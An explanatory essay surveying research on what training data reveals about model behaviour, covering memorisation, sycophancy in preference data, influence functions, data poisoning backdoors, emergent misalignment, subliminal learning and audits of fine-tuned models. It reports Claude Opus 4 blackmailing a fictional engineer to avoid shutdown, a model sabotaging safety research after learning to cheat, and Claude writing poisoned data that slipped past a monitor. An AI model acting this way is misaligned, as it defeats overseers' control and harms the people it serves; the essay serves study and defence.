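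An auditor who also had the earlier documents might have guessed correctly, but a small change to the examples could have made that guess wrong. Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples with cases that favoured profit over the charter. The first copy's rate of following the charter fell from 90% to 13%, despite the 190 million tokens it had already trained on, so the amount of text on each side is a poor guide to the outcome. Ordinary conversation did not reveal the change, because the model still endorsed the charter about as often as before. Running the model revealed it only because the researchers tested cases in which the motives conflicted.

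### Facts and repeated passages

Some behaviour can be predicted from simple counts of training documents. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) counted the pretraining documents that mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. Facts that appear often might also be easier to learn, so the researchers trained a smaller model after removing the relevant documents for some of the questions. Its accuracy on those questions fell, which is good evidence that the documents had caused the higher accuracy.

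*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) examined how the frequency of facts in training data relates to the way models represent them internally. For relations such as the one between a country and its capital, OLMo-7B consistently formed a simple internal encoding once the paired names had appeared together about 1,000 times in the training data.

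A model may not be able to use a fact in every form, even if the fact appears many times in its training data. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity when given the parent only 33% of the time. The same sentence on the web supports both answers, so a search of the training data would not have revealed the difference.

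Counts also help to predict memorisation, a model's ability to reproduce training text word for word. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks*, found that models generated a passage that occurred ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that occurred once. To test the effect of repetition, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into pretraining data, choosing at random how many copies of each to add, and trained models on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. For the same number of copies, models trained on more data memorised a passage less well. An auditor who finds a password 50 times therefore also needs to know how much other text the model trained on.

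How much training data a model reproduces also depends on how the auditor prompts it. Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, gave a model with 6 billion weights the beginnings of passages from its training data. It completed 33% of them exactly when given 50 tokens and 65% when given 450. A model that fails to reproduce a passage from a short prompt may therefore still reproduce it from a longer one.

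Prediction is less reliable for a single work. *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models* (Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) tested books from Books3, a collection that several developers have used for training. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised some famous books almost entirely, including the first Harry Potter novel, but had not memorised most of the others. Each book may appear only once in Books3, but passages from famous novels recur across the web, so counting copies in one collection can greatly underestimate how often a passage appears in the training data.

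### What preference data rewards

Preference data seems a more direct guide to behaviour, because it records the kinds of answer a developer has chosen to encourage. One long-standing worry is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter users or agree with them when they are wrong. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that agreement with the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred in preference data from Anthropic.

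Sharma and colleagues had to decide in advance which features to check. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, describe a tool that finds the features itself:

1. A general-purpose text model turns each of the two answers into a list of numbers, and the tool subtracts one list from the other.
2. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks complicated signals into a few simpler parts, learns 32 features from these differences. Each pair of answers activates about four of them.
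3. A language model reads pairs that strongly activate a feature and describes it in words, such as "uses emojis". A second check discards descriptions that don't match the feature on new pairs.
4. A regression estimates how much each feature affects the odds that people prefer an answer.

The regression is

$$\Pr(y=1) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma \ell).$$

Here $y = 1$ means that people preferred the first answer, $z_j$ is how much more of feature $j$ that answer shows, and $\ell$ is the difference in length. The tool controls for length because people often prefer longer answers. The function $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability, $\alpha$ is a constant, and the estimated $\beta_j$ and $\gamma$ give the strength of each effect. The table gives some of the results as changes in how often an answer wins.

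| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena (votes by visitors to a chatbot comparison site) | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's preference data) | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Uses slang or informal language | +7 |

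LMArena's voters tended to vote against refusals, while HH-RLHF's annotators preferred them for violent or illegal requests, so a developer who mixes the two datasets may train a model on contradictory signals. Movva and colleagues point out that the features they found correlate with people's choices but may not be what people were responding to. A model can still learn these correlations, whether or not they reflect anyone's reasons. The researchers also changed the LMArena labels that rewarded compliance on harmful examples, and training on the corrected data raised a standard safety score by 37%. Because they intervened on the data, this result supports the view that the original labels made models less safe.

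Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, checked such predictions against a trained model. They used Dolci, the open data behind Olmo 3, and started with an already fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the model's internal activity into features, and noted which features were stronger in the preferred answers than the rejected ones. Then they trained the model on the preferences and measured how its answers changed. For features across the whole dataset, the predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in the changes ($R^2 = 0.9$). For features tied to particular kinds of prompt, some of which make up only about 0.1% of the data, the predictions accounted for 58%.

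The method found some odd patterns in Dolci, a widely used dataset. In a group of speculative physics questions, the preferred answers tended to go along with the user's ideas, and after training the model praised users with such ideas more. Other examples rewarded answers to unsafe requests, and the trained model refused fewer harmful requests. The researchers tested the correlations on prompts from Dolci, which is easier than predicting behaviour on unfamiliar prompts. The method also requires the internal activity of the model from before preference training, so an auditor with only the dataset could not use it.

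The model already scored high on broader tests of flattery before preference training, which changed those scores little. Bhalla and colleagues found few clearly sycophantic examples in the preference data outside the physics group. Sharma and colleagues had likewise found sycophancy in models at the start of reinforcement learning. An auditor who reads only the preference data can therefore find a local cause of flattery but miss most of what produced it.

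### Forecasting before training

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ask in *Alignment Forecasting* whether an AI can predict bad behaviour from a fine-tuning dataset before anyone trains on it. They fine-tuned 17 models on a total of 32 datasets and checked for 16 faults, such as deception and sycophancy. Some datasets contained deliberately flawed answers that safety filters had failed to catch, some were harmless, and others mixed the two. For each fault, the researchers gave the model 200 multiple-choice questions before and after training. They counted the fault as emerging if the model chose bad answers significantly more often after training and the increase was larger than harmless training would produce.

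Each forecaster's score was the chance that it gave a higher forecast to a randomly chosen case in which the fault emerged than to a randomly chosen case in which it did not. Guessing scores 0.5. The best current models, reading 100 examples each, scored between 0.48 and 0.65. A more elaborate system, in which an AI auditor searched the whole dataset and rated how strongly the data encouraged each fault, scored 0.80. A simple statistical formula combined these ratings with how often the fault emerged in general and how often the model already chose bad answers before training on the dataset.

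The result shows that a dataset can contain evidence about a model nobody has trained yet, even when the model is stronger than any used to build the forecaster. But on a test set with equal numbers of good and bad outcomes, the forecaster was right only 69.7% of the time. Each dataset had just 1,000 examples, and Chen and colleagues don't know whether the method would work for reinforcement learning or pretraining. They also used the forecasts to remove suspicious examples from real data. This often reduced bad answers on the multiple-choice questions but had no clear benefit in open-ended conversations.

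*From Data to Behavior* (2026) approaches the same problem by feeding a summary of the data into the model's internal activity before training. It starts from the observation that neither people nor leading AI models can reliably spot the relevant signals by reading the data. Experiments with innocuous-looking data have shown that even a careful reader cannot see some of these signals.

### Retraining without the example

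Tracing behaviour backwards is a question of the fourth kind, about why a model did something. The ideal test is to train the model again without the suspected example and see whether the behaviour changes. As the 100 versions of BERT showed, two training runs can differ by chance, so the comparison has to average over several runs. Let $D$ be the training data, $z_m$ the example, $r$ the random choices made in training and $\theta(D, r)$ the resulting weights. Let $f$ measure the behaviour, for instance as the log of the probability that the model gives to a particular answer. The effect of the example is

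$$\Delta_m = \mathbb{E}_r\big[f(\theta(D, r))\big] - \mathbb{E}_r\big[f(\theta(D \setminus z_m, r))\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_r$ means the average over random choices and $D \setminus z_m$ is the data without the example.

Nobody can afford to do this for every document in a pretraining collection. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a shortcut from statistics that estimates the effect from a single trained model. If $\hat\theta$ is its weights and $n$ the number of training examples, then

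$$\Delta_m \approx -\frac{1}{n}\, \nabla f(\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z_m, \hat\theta).$$

$L(z_m, \hat\theta)$ is the loss, or prediction error, on the example. Its gradient, $\nabla L$, lists how quickly that error would change if each weight increased slightly, and $\nabla f$ does the same for the behaviour. The symbol $\top$ turns $\nabla f$ from a column into a row so that the multiplication produces a single number. $H$ is the Hessian, a table of how sharply the average loss curves as pairs of weights change. Multiplying by its inverse, $H^{-1}$, converts the example's gradient into an estimate of how far that example moved the weights. A positive result means the example made the behaviour stronger.

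The gradients and the Hessian depend on the trained parameters $\hat\theta$, so an auditor with only the training data can't compute them. Ordinary black-box access is not enough either, because outputs don't reveal gradients. An auditor could train a stand-in model on the same data, but the results would describe the stand-in rather than the audited model.

The shortcut uses the Hessian, which has about $4.9 \times 10^{19}$ entries for a model with 7 billion weights, so researchers have to approximate it. The formula also assumes that training has settled at a single best set of weights, which is rarely true of large neural networks. *If Influence Functions Are the Answer, Then What Is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) found that influence estimates often agree poorly with actual retraining. Repeated passages can also seem unimportant when each copy is assessed separately. If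 a training set contains 60 copies of a passage, removing one changes almost nothing, even if together they fully explain the behaviour. Auditors can instead estimate the effect of removing all the copies.

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) at Anthropic scaled the method to models with up to 52 billion weights. They examined an answer in which a model objected to being shut down. For a small model, the most influential text shared a phrase with the answer but was otherwise irrelevant. For the largest model, the influential texts shared themes with the answer, such as survival and AIs with humanlike emotions.

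*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) introduces a tool that takes an answer from one of the Allen Institute's open models and searches trillions of tokens of its training data for word-for-word matches. The tool finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear exactly in the data, keeps the more distinctive ones and shows documents that contain them, usually within seconds. It needs a stored answer and an index of the training data, but not the model's weights.

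These matches can help show whether an answer copies a known source or repeats a published error. They can't identify what caused the answer, and the tool's makers warn against reading them that way. A common phrase may appear in thousands of documents, so removing the one displayed would make no difference. A document can also influence an answer without sharing distinctive wording with it, as the texts about survival apparently did in the study by Grosse and colleagues.

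### Did stories about hostile AI lead Claude to blackmail?

In 2025, Anthropic tested AI models in fictional scenarios that gave them a goal and an unethical way to pursue it. In one, the model read company emails showing that a man named Kyle was about to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs. In May 2026, Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* reported that the company attributed this mainly to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation".

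The technical account, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), is more cautious, saying that the model "most likely" learned such expectations from science fiction. They argue that Claude's safety training consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats and did not prepare it to act as an agent with tools. In an unfamiliar situation, it treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what pretraining had taught it about how AI characters behave.

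One piece of evidence counts against the rival explanation that later training had accidentally rewarded blackmail. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account for the public, reports that the company ran a reduced version of that training on a smaller model. Bad behaviour fell slightly and then levelled off, whereas accidental rewards should have made it more common. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This fits the idea that safety training had changed the character called Claude more than the model's expectations of AI in general, but it doesn't show where those expectations came from.

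In the main intervention, the researchers trained a base model on 14 million tokens of fiction about AIs that behave well, then gave it ordinary chat training. They compared it with a model that had not been trained on the stories. The stories significantly reduced misbehaviour, although they were not about blackmail. A larger set that also included documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

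This shows that text about AI characters can change the behaviour, which is a necessary part of Anthropic's explanation. It is weaker evidence that hostile fiction caused the blackmail, because training on very different data also reduced misbehaviour. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude on 3 million tokens of chats in which it advised people about their own ethical dilemmas. Across three tests of this kind, that worked about as well as training on 85 million tokens of near-copies of the tests, which had cut misbehaviour from 22% to about 1%. Removing the hostile fiction and training again would test the explanation more directly, but the researchers describe no such run.

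Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, came closer to it. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, varying only the text about AI, and asked them to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of scenarios. For some scenarios, they had written synthetic documents about AIs in similar situations and had added them to the training data of two of the models. The other scenarios had no matching documents. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action.

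| Pretraining data | Questions with matching documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The second row is the best available evidence for a causal link, because the researchers removed the suspected material and bad choices became less common. But the filter caught AI discussion in general, including news, safety research and fiction, and flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data. Adding accounts of bad AI had a modest effect, and no effect on the questions without matching documents. After fine-tuning and preference training, the model trained on those accounts chose the bad action less often than the one trained on ordinary web text.

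Anthropic's explanation is therefore plausible, and experiments on small models support the broader claim that training text about AI affects how a model acts. Nobody has shown that fiction in particular was responsible, or that removing it would have stopped Claude from blackmailing Kyle. A proper test would require pretraining a model of Claude's size several times, with and without the stories. Tice and colleagues trained much smaller models, each of which took about 20,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s, and they could not afford to repeat any of the runs with a different random start.

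## Can data that looks harmless still change how a model behaves?

An auditor can read a training set carefully and still not see how it will change a model. The documents that matter may be too rare to turn up in a sample. Examples of one narrow fault may make the model behave badly in unrelated situations. Text written by another AI may pass on that AI's preferences without mentioning them. Examples that have no effect alone may have a large effect when combined with others.

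### A few hundred documents

Many poisoning attacks aim to create a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as an odd phrase. Earlier research on pretraining assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the data, for instance 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would mean planting 260 million tokens.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, generally giving the larger models more text. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 it worked at every model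 size, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

The gibberish in these documents is easy to notice, but few auditors would ever open one of them. If the average document in the largest training set were 1,000 tokens long, a random sample of 3,000 documents would have about a 0.3% chance of including any of the 250. Testing the trained model could also miss the effect, because the model writes normally until someone enters the trigger.

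Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack's success. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. They did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the fine-tuning and safety training that follow, so the study shows that a small amount of text can plant a backdoor, but not that the backdoor would still work in a finished chatbot.

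### Narrow faults with broad effects

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on coding answers that contained security flaws users had not asked for. According to *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, the models then encouraged users to harm themselves, said that AI should enslave humans and made sexist remarks. This is known as emergent misalignment. A misaligned model acts against its developers' intentions, often harmfully. Experts whom the researchers surveyed before publication had not expected these results.

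A programmer who read this dataset could have found the security flaws, but would have had little reason to predict that a model trained on it would talk about enslaving humans. The flaws alone don't determine the outcome. In his 2025 talk *Emergent Misalignment*, Owain Evans, one of the researchers, described a version of the dataset in which the user asked for insecure code and gave a reason. Training on that version produced almost no misalignment, although a security scanner would report flaws in both versions. Evans also said that the model trained on the original data still refused most harmful requests, so a standard test of refusals could miss the change.

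*We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* lists one proposed explanation, that a generally misaligned model fits the narrow examples with less error than one that misbehaves only in that area. Another proposed explanation is that training makes the model adopt a villainous character. Other kinds of data have had similar effects. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit, Evans described a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks while Anthropic was training it. When researchers had it help with safety research in a real codebase, it tried to sabotage the work.

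Examples that look equally bad can have very different effects on a model. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) selected small subsets of a harmful dataset using each example's estimated influence. Training on one 5% subset produced misaligned answers up to 60% of the time, while training on a different 5% produced them 20% of the time.

Ordinary data can also make a model less safe. *From Data to Behavior* reports that Qwen3-14B gave unsafe answers to 40.75% of test prompts before fine-tuning and 44.85% after training on instructions and answers with no harmful content. Training on secure code raised the rate to 47.85%, slightly more than training on insecure code did (45.4%). Someone judging the two code datasets by appearance would have expected the opposite order. These are small differences on one model, and the test measured unsafe answers to hostile prompts, not harmful behavior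 that arises unprompted.

### Preferences hidden in numbers and paraphrases

Developers often train one model, the student, on text written by another, the teacher. Cloud and colleagues discovered in 2025 that a student can acquire a teacher's trait from text that has nothing to do with the trait, an effect they called subliminal learning. Their basic experiment had five steps:

1. They gave the teacher a system prompt, which is a standing instruction that comes before a conversation, telling it that it loved owls.
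2. They had it continue lists of numbers.
3. They discarded any answer that was not a plain list of numbers.
4. They fine-tuned a student on the remaining lists. The student was the same model as the teacher, without the prompt about owls.
5. They asked the student to name its favourite animal.

The student chose owls 48 percentage points more often than it had before training. Teachers fine-tuned to be misaligned passed on their misalignment in the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations.

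*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) tested ordinary English rather than lists of numbers, which are unusual training data. The researchers told a teacher model that it loved dolphins and had it repeatedly paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects, such as microscopes. An AI judge discarded paraphrases that changed the meaning, and a filter removed any with words linked to dolphins. The researchers then fine-tuned one student model on 10,000 of these paraphrases and another on paraphrases the same teacher wrote without being told it loved dolphins. The first student named dolphins as its favourite animal 19.1 percentage points more often than the second.

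The teacher also paraphrased sentences that insulted dolphins, for example by calling them vicious bullies. The paraphrases kept the insults, but training on them still raised the student's preference for dolphins by 18.1 points. An auditor who read this dataset would probably have predicted a decrease.

The effect varied by animal. It was 11.1 points for eagles with unrelated sentences and 12.8 with insulting ones, under 3 points for elephants and wolves, and not statistically significant for owls. Gisler and colleagues relied on AI judges and did not have people systematically check whether the paraphrases kept their meaning, so the paraphrases may have contained slight hints of the preference. They also used GPT-4.1 nano as both teacher and student, so their result doesn't show that a faithful paraphrase can carry a preference from one kind of model to another.

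### Why the same data affects one model and not another

Part of the explanation for the role of the shared starting point is mathematical. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the original weights $\theta_0$ by a small amount $\delta$. For any input, its outputs then differ from the original model's by about $J\delta$, where $J$ is a table of how quickly each output changes as each weight changes. Now let a student that also starts at $\theta_0$ take one small training step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. Its weights move by $\eta J^\top J\delta$, where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Multiplying this movement by $\delta$ shows whether it goes in the teacher's direction:

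$$\delta^\top\big(\eta J^\top J\delta\big) = \eta\,\lVert J\delta\rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

The result is never negative, so the step can't move the student away from the teacher, whatever the input was about, even if it was just a list of numbers. The guarantee no longer holds for a student with different starting weights, because its $J$ is different. Cloud and colleagues proved a more general theorem of this kind.

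The calculation applies to a teacher whose weights have changed, but a teacher whose preference for owls comes from a system prompt still has the original weights. For such cases, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) propose in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* that the prompt shifts the teacher's choice of numbers through accidental connections in its weights. The student has the same connections, so learning to produce those numbers also strengthens its preference for owls. In a model without those connections, the numbers have no link to owls.

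To test whether the link between owls and numbers is accidental, Hadley and Gultepe added random noise to the weights and used the same noisy copy as teacher and student. If the model had learned a meaningful link, the noise should have weakened it. Instead, subliminal learning became 1.9 times as strong in Google's Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Meta's Llama. The researchers don't regard this as proof that accidental connections are the only cause.

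Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that subliminal learning depends on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on instead of all the weights. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. One student model named wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% without a system prompt.

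A dataset may still carry the signal when a student model fails to learn from it. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) found that two Llama models learned almost nothing from their teachers' numbers under the usual training method, but acquired the teachers' preference when training changed only the part of each model that represents individual tokens. An auditor therefore can't classify such a dataset as safe or unsafe without knowing which model a developer will train on it, and how.

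*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes a related attack that worked even when the teacher and student were different models. It survived 11 defences applied to the data, including having another model paraphrase every example.

### Examples that matter only in combination

Auditors usually judge documents one at a time, but a model learns from all of them together. Qureshi's write-up of the 80,000 Hours interview describes an experiment in which a model began to identify as Adolf Hitler after researchers fine-tuned it on personal facts that were harmless individually but together matched him.

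Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that adding clean data can make poisoned data more effective. They instructed a teacher model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A student model trained on these lists never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the same teacher had written without the instruction, for users with other names or no name. After training on the mixture, the student answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

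Extra training does not explain the change. Training on the 5,000 lists alone had no effect, even when it ran for as many steps as training on the mixture. Using 20 times as many poisoned lists without clean data produced German in at most 4% of answers. The same pattern appeared with other kinds of data, including some that involved no teacher model.

| Behaviour when the trigger is present | Poisoned data alone | With clean examples |
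|---|---|---|
| Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Writes as if in the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Gives misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Misreads other handwritten digits as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

Clarke and colleagues' explanation resembles the problem of the cows that always stood on grass. In the poisoned data, the name Michael and the task of continuing a list always occur together, so training can link the German teacher's influence to either. It tends to link it to the task, which is the more prominent of the two, and ordinary conversations don't involve that task. The clean lists contain the task without the influence, which leaves the name as the better predictor. A simple statistical model gives the share of the trait that should appear in conversations that mention the name:

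$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}.$$

Here $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The constants $a$ and $c$ set how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the name. With the illustrative values $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give an $L$ of about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 76%, while adding unrelated ones ($q = 0$) leaves it at 3%. Similarly, in the experiment with German, replacing the clean lists with general instructions reduced the rate to zero.

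This is a problem for a developer who buys data from several suppliers and checks each batch separately. Even a trial model trained on the suspicious batch could seem safe, because the behaviour appears only after that batch is mixed with other data. Clarke and colleagues built their poisoned data deliberately and, apart from the digit classifier, tested only two small language models. They don't know whether the effect occurs in pretraining or in fully fine-tuned larger models.

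An attacker can also search for data that a particular filter will pass. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic had Claude write training data meant to misalign a small research model and get past a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses. Claude succeeded after enough attempts, mostly with fiction and role-play. However, Claude could practise against the monitor, which an outside attacker might not be able to do, and Anthropic uses such monitors as one of several defences.

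### Checks that don't depend on reading the text

Gisler and colleagues suggest two responses to subliminal learning but did not test either. One is to keep provenance records that show which model wrote each piece of training data, though text collected from the web rarely comes with such records. The other is to test the model that wrote the data, called the teacher, directly for unwanted traits. A teacher with a preference for dolphins will usually state it in its answers if asked, even if its paraphrases reveal nothing. But the auditor must be able to run the teacher with the same system prompt it had when it wrote the data, and must think to test for the right trait.

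Other methods run a model over the data to detect signals that readers can't see. *From Data to Behavior* runs the training examples through a model before fine-tuning, averages the internal activity they produce, and adds that average to the model's activity while it answers test questions. For one dataset, the method predicted that Qwen3-14B would choose pandas 25.8% of the time, and after training it chose them 30% of the time. A keyword search and GPT-4o found nothing in the same data.

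Its other predictions were less accurate. It forecast a 22% preference for Ronald Reagan, but the trained model chose Reagan 98.4% of the time. It predicted that a preference for New York City would rise from 75.8% to 83%, but the preference fell to 3.4%. The researchers also picked the best result from a range of settings, which an auditor who didn't know the answer could not do. They did not test mixtures of biased and normal data.

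Hu and colleagues' method, SALVE, tries to recover the instruction that the teacher received. If a teacher with system prompt $s^*$ wrote the answers $y$ to the questions $x$, then $s^*$ should make those answers more probable than any other prompt would. The method therefore looks for the prompt $s$ that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[-\log p_{\theta_0}(y \mid x, s)\big].$$

The method first finds a string of numbers that works as a prompt, then has the model put it into words and keeps the sentences that best predict the data. It produced a prompt naming the right animal in 18 of 20 runs on number lists from teacher models with a preference for cats, dogs, eagles or owls. Another method, in which GPT-5.4-mini read examples and proposed prompts, never did.

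SALVE also found traces of flattery and malice in 25,000 pairs that the researchers had selected from real preference data to encourage those traits. The method worked for most of the models they tried, including ones unrelated to the model that made the selection. Because SALVE can recover a trait that a student fails to learn, it might detect data like the German teacher's lists before anyone mixes them with clean examples, but Hu and colleagues did not test this.

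The method needs white-box access to a suitable model. The recovered prompts can include invented details, and a single prompt may describe only the strongest influence in a dataset. Hu and colleagues tested the method on datasets built to contain a hidden trait, so it is uncertain how well it works on ordinary training data, where an auditor doesn't know whether there is anything to find.

*Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) looks for the trait in the trained weights instead. Its method, STIFLE, fine-tunes the same model separately on several datasets from one teacher and records how the weights change each time. If $\bar\Delta$ is the average change and $S$ measures how much the changes vary between datasets, the estimated direction of the trait is proportional to $S^{-1}\bar\Delta$. This emphasizes changes that are nearly the same every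 time, because the method assumes that a teacher's trait affects everything it writes while the skills needed vary from task to task.

In tests with animal preferences, STIFLE identified the trait without any information about what it was, and removing the trait had little effect on the model's performance. An auditor needs several varied datasets, and again needs provenance records, this time to show that the datasets came from the same teacher. STIFLE returns a direction even when there is no hidden trait, so the auditor has to amplify that direction in the model's weights and check whether the model's behaviour changes.

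## How much do auditors gain from having the model as well as the data?

Auditors can miss a backdoor when they test a model, but they can't confirm what the model learned just by reading its training data. Egler and colleagues gave the same AI auditor different sets of tools to measure how much each kind of access adds.

### Eight harmful models and five benign ones

Companies such as OpenAI let customers upload a dataset and receive a fine-tuned version of a commercial model. A customer can misuse this service to remove the model's safeguards. The company has the dataset, the original model and the fine-tuned model, and wants to detect misuse before the customer can use the fine-tuned one.

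Egler and colleagues made eight harmful versions of GPT models by copying published attacks. Some attacks hid harmful material in a code, some depended on a particular instruction or trigger, one used ordinary data with 1% bad examples mixed in, and another used subliminal learning. OpenAI's moderation filter, which checks examples one at a time, flagged nothing in most of these datasets. The researchers also made five benign versions, using data such as ordinary instructions, facts about proteins and text in Kashmiri.

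The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4, could use its tools in any order and any number of times. It then gave the model it was auditing a risk score from 0 to 10, and the researchers counted that model as harmful if the score reached a chosen threshold. With a lower threshold, more harmful models are caught but more benign ones are wrongly flagged. Claude audited every model 20 times with each set of tools, for a total of 160 audits of harmful models and 100 of benign ones per set. A false positive rate of 1% therefore means that one of the 100 audits of benign models wrongly flagged the model as harmful.

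| Tools | Detection rate at 1% false positives | Detection rate at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the original and fine-tuned models | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Standard benchmark | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Dataset | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Dataset and queries | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Dataset, queries and standard benchmark | 35.6% | 58.8% |
| Dataset, queries and a summary of the whole dataset | 43.7% | 51.1% |
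| Dataset, queries and adapted benchmark | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| Dataset, queries, adapted benchmark and summary | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| All of these and the ability to run code | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The standard benchmark sends the model 330 harmful requests and measures how often it complies. The dataset alone worked better than either queries or the benchmark alone, both of which require a running model. At the 1% rate, the auditor did best with both the dataset and the models.

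### Why the data tells the auditor what to ask

Many of the harmful models seemed fairly safe when the researchers made harmful requests in plain English. They complied far more often when a request took the form the attacker had taught them, such as a code or a trigger phrase. An auditor without the dataset would have to guess that form.

In one audit, Claude read three training examples, worked out the code they used, and sent a harmful request in that code to both models. The original model replied that the message looked scrambled. The fine-tuned model gave a harmful answer in the same code, which Claude decoded. The adapted benchmark extends this test to 330 requests. The auditor writes instructions for converting them all into the suspected form and, if necessary, for decoding the replies.

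Some of the improvement came from reading more of the data. With the basic dataset tool, Claude read one example at a time and usually saw only a few. The summary tool had a smaller Claude model read the entire dataset in batches and report anything suspicious. Adding it to the dataset and queries raised detection from 20.3% to 43.7%, although it gave the auditor no new way to test the model. It also helped the auditor find the attack in which only 1% of the examples were bad. Egler and colleagues did not try the summary without access to the models, so it's unclear how much thorough reading alone could achieve.

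### Why more tools did not always help

Adding the summary to the adapted benchmark reduced detection from 47.7% to 4.2% at the 1% rate, but raised it slightly at the 5% rate. With more tools, Claude gave higher risk scores to some benign models as well as to harmful ones. Because there were only 100 benign audits, a few high scores among them can raise the threshold above the scores of most harmful models. The detection rates at 1% are therefore unstable, and the ability to run code probably explains little of the increase from 4.2% to 56.2%.

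Another measure, which doesn't require choosing a threshold, is the chance that an audit of a harmful model scored higher than an audit of a benign one. This was 0.56 with queries alone, 0.85 with the dataset alone, 0.87 with the dataset, queries and the adapted benchmark, and 0.81 with all tools. By this measure, auditors who had the dataset gained almost nothing from also having access to the models. Model access helped mainly at strict thresholds, which matter to a company that doesn't want to block legitimate customers.

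Some of the false positives were understandable. The model trained on Kashmiri text occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests, although its answers were not very helpful or coherent. An auditor with better tools is more likely to notice when harmless fine-tuning has weakened a model's safeguards. A skilled enough auditor may be able to get harmful answers even from a benign model, so the company has to decide how much weakening it will accept.

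Repeating the audit helped about as much as adding tools. Egler and colleagues ran ten audits with the dataset and queries, then had another copy of Claude review the results, investigate further and give a final score. This procedure detected 49.4% of harmful models with no false positives, compared with 5.6% for single audits with the same tools. A single audit cost about $1, while the average fine-tuning job cost $120.

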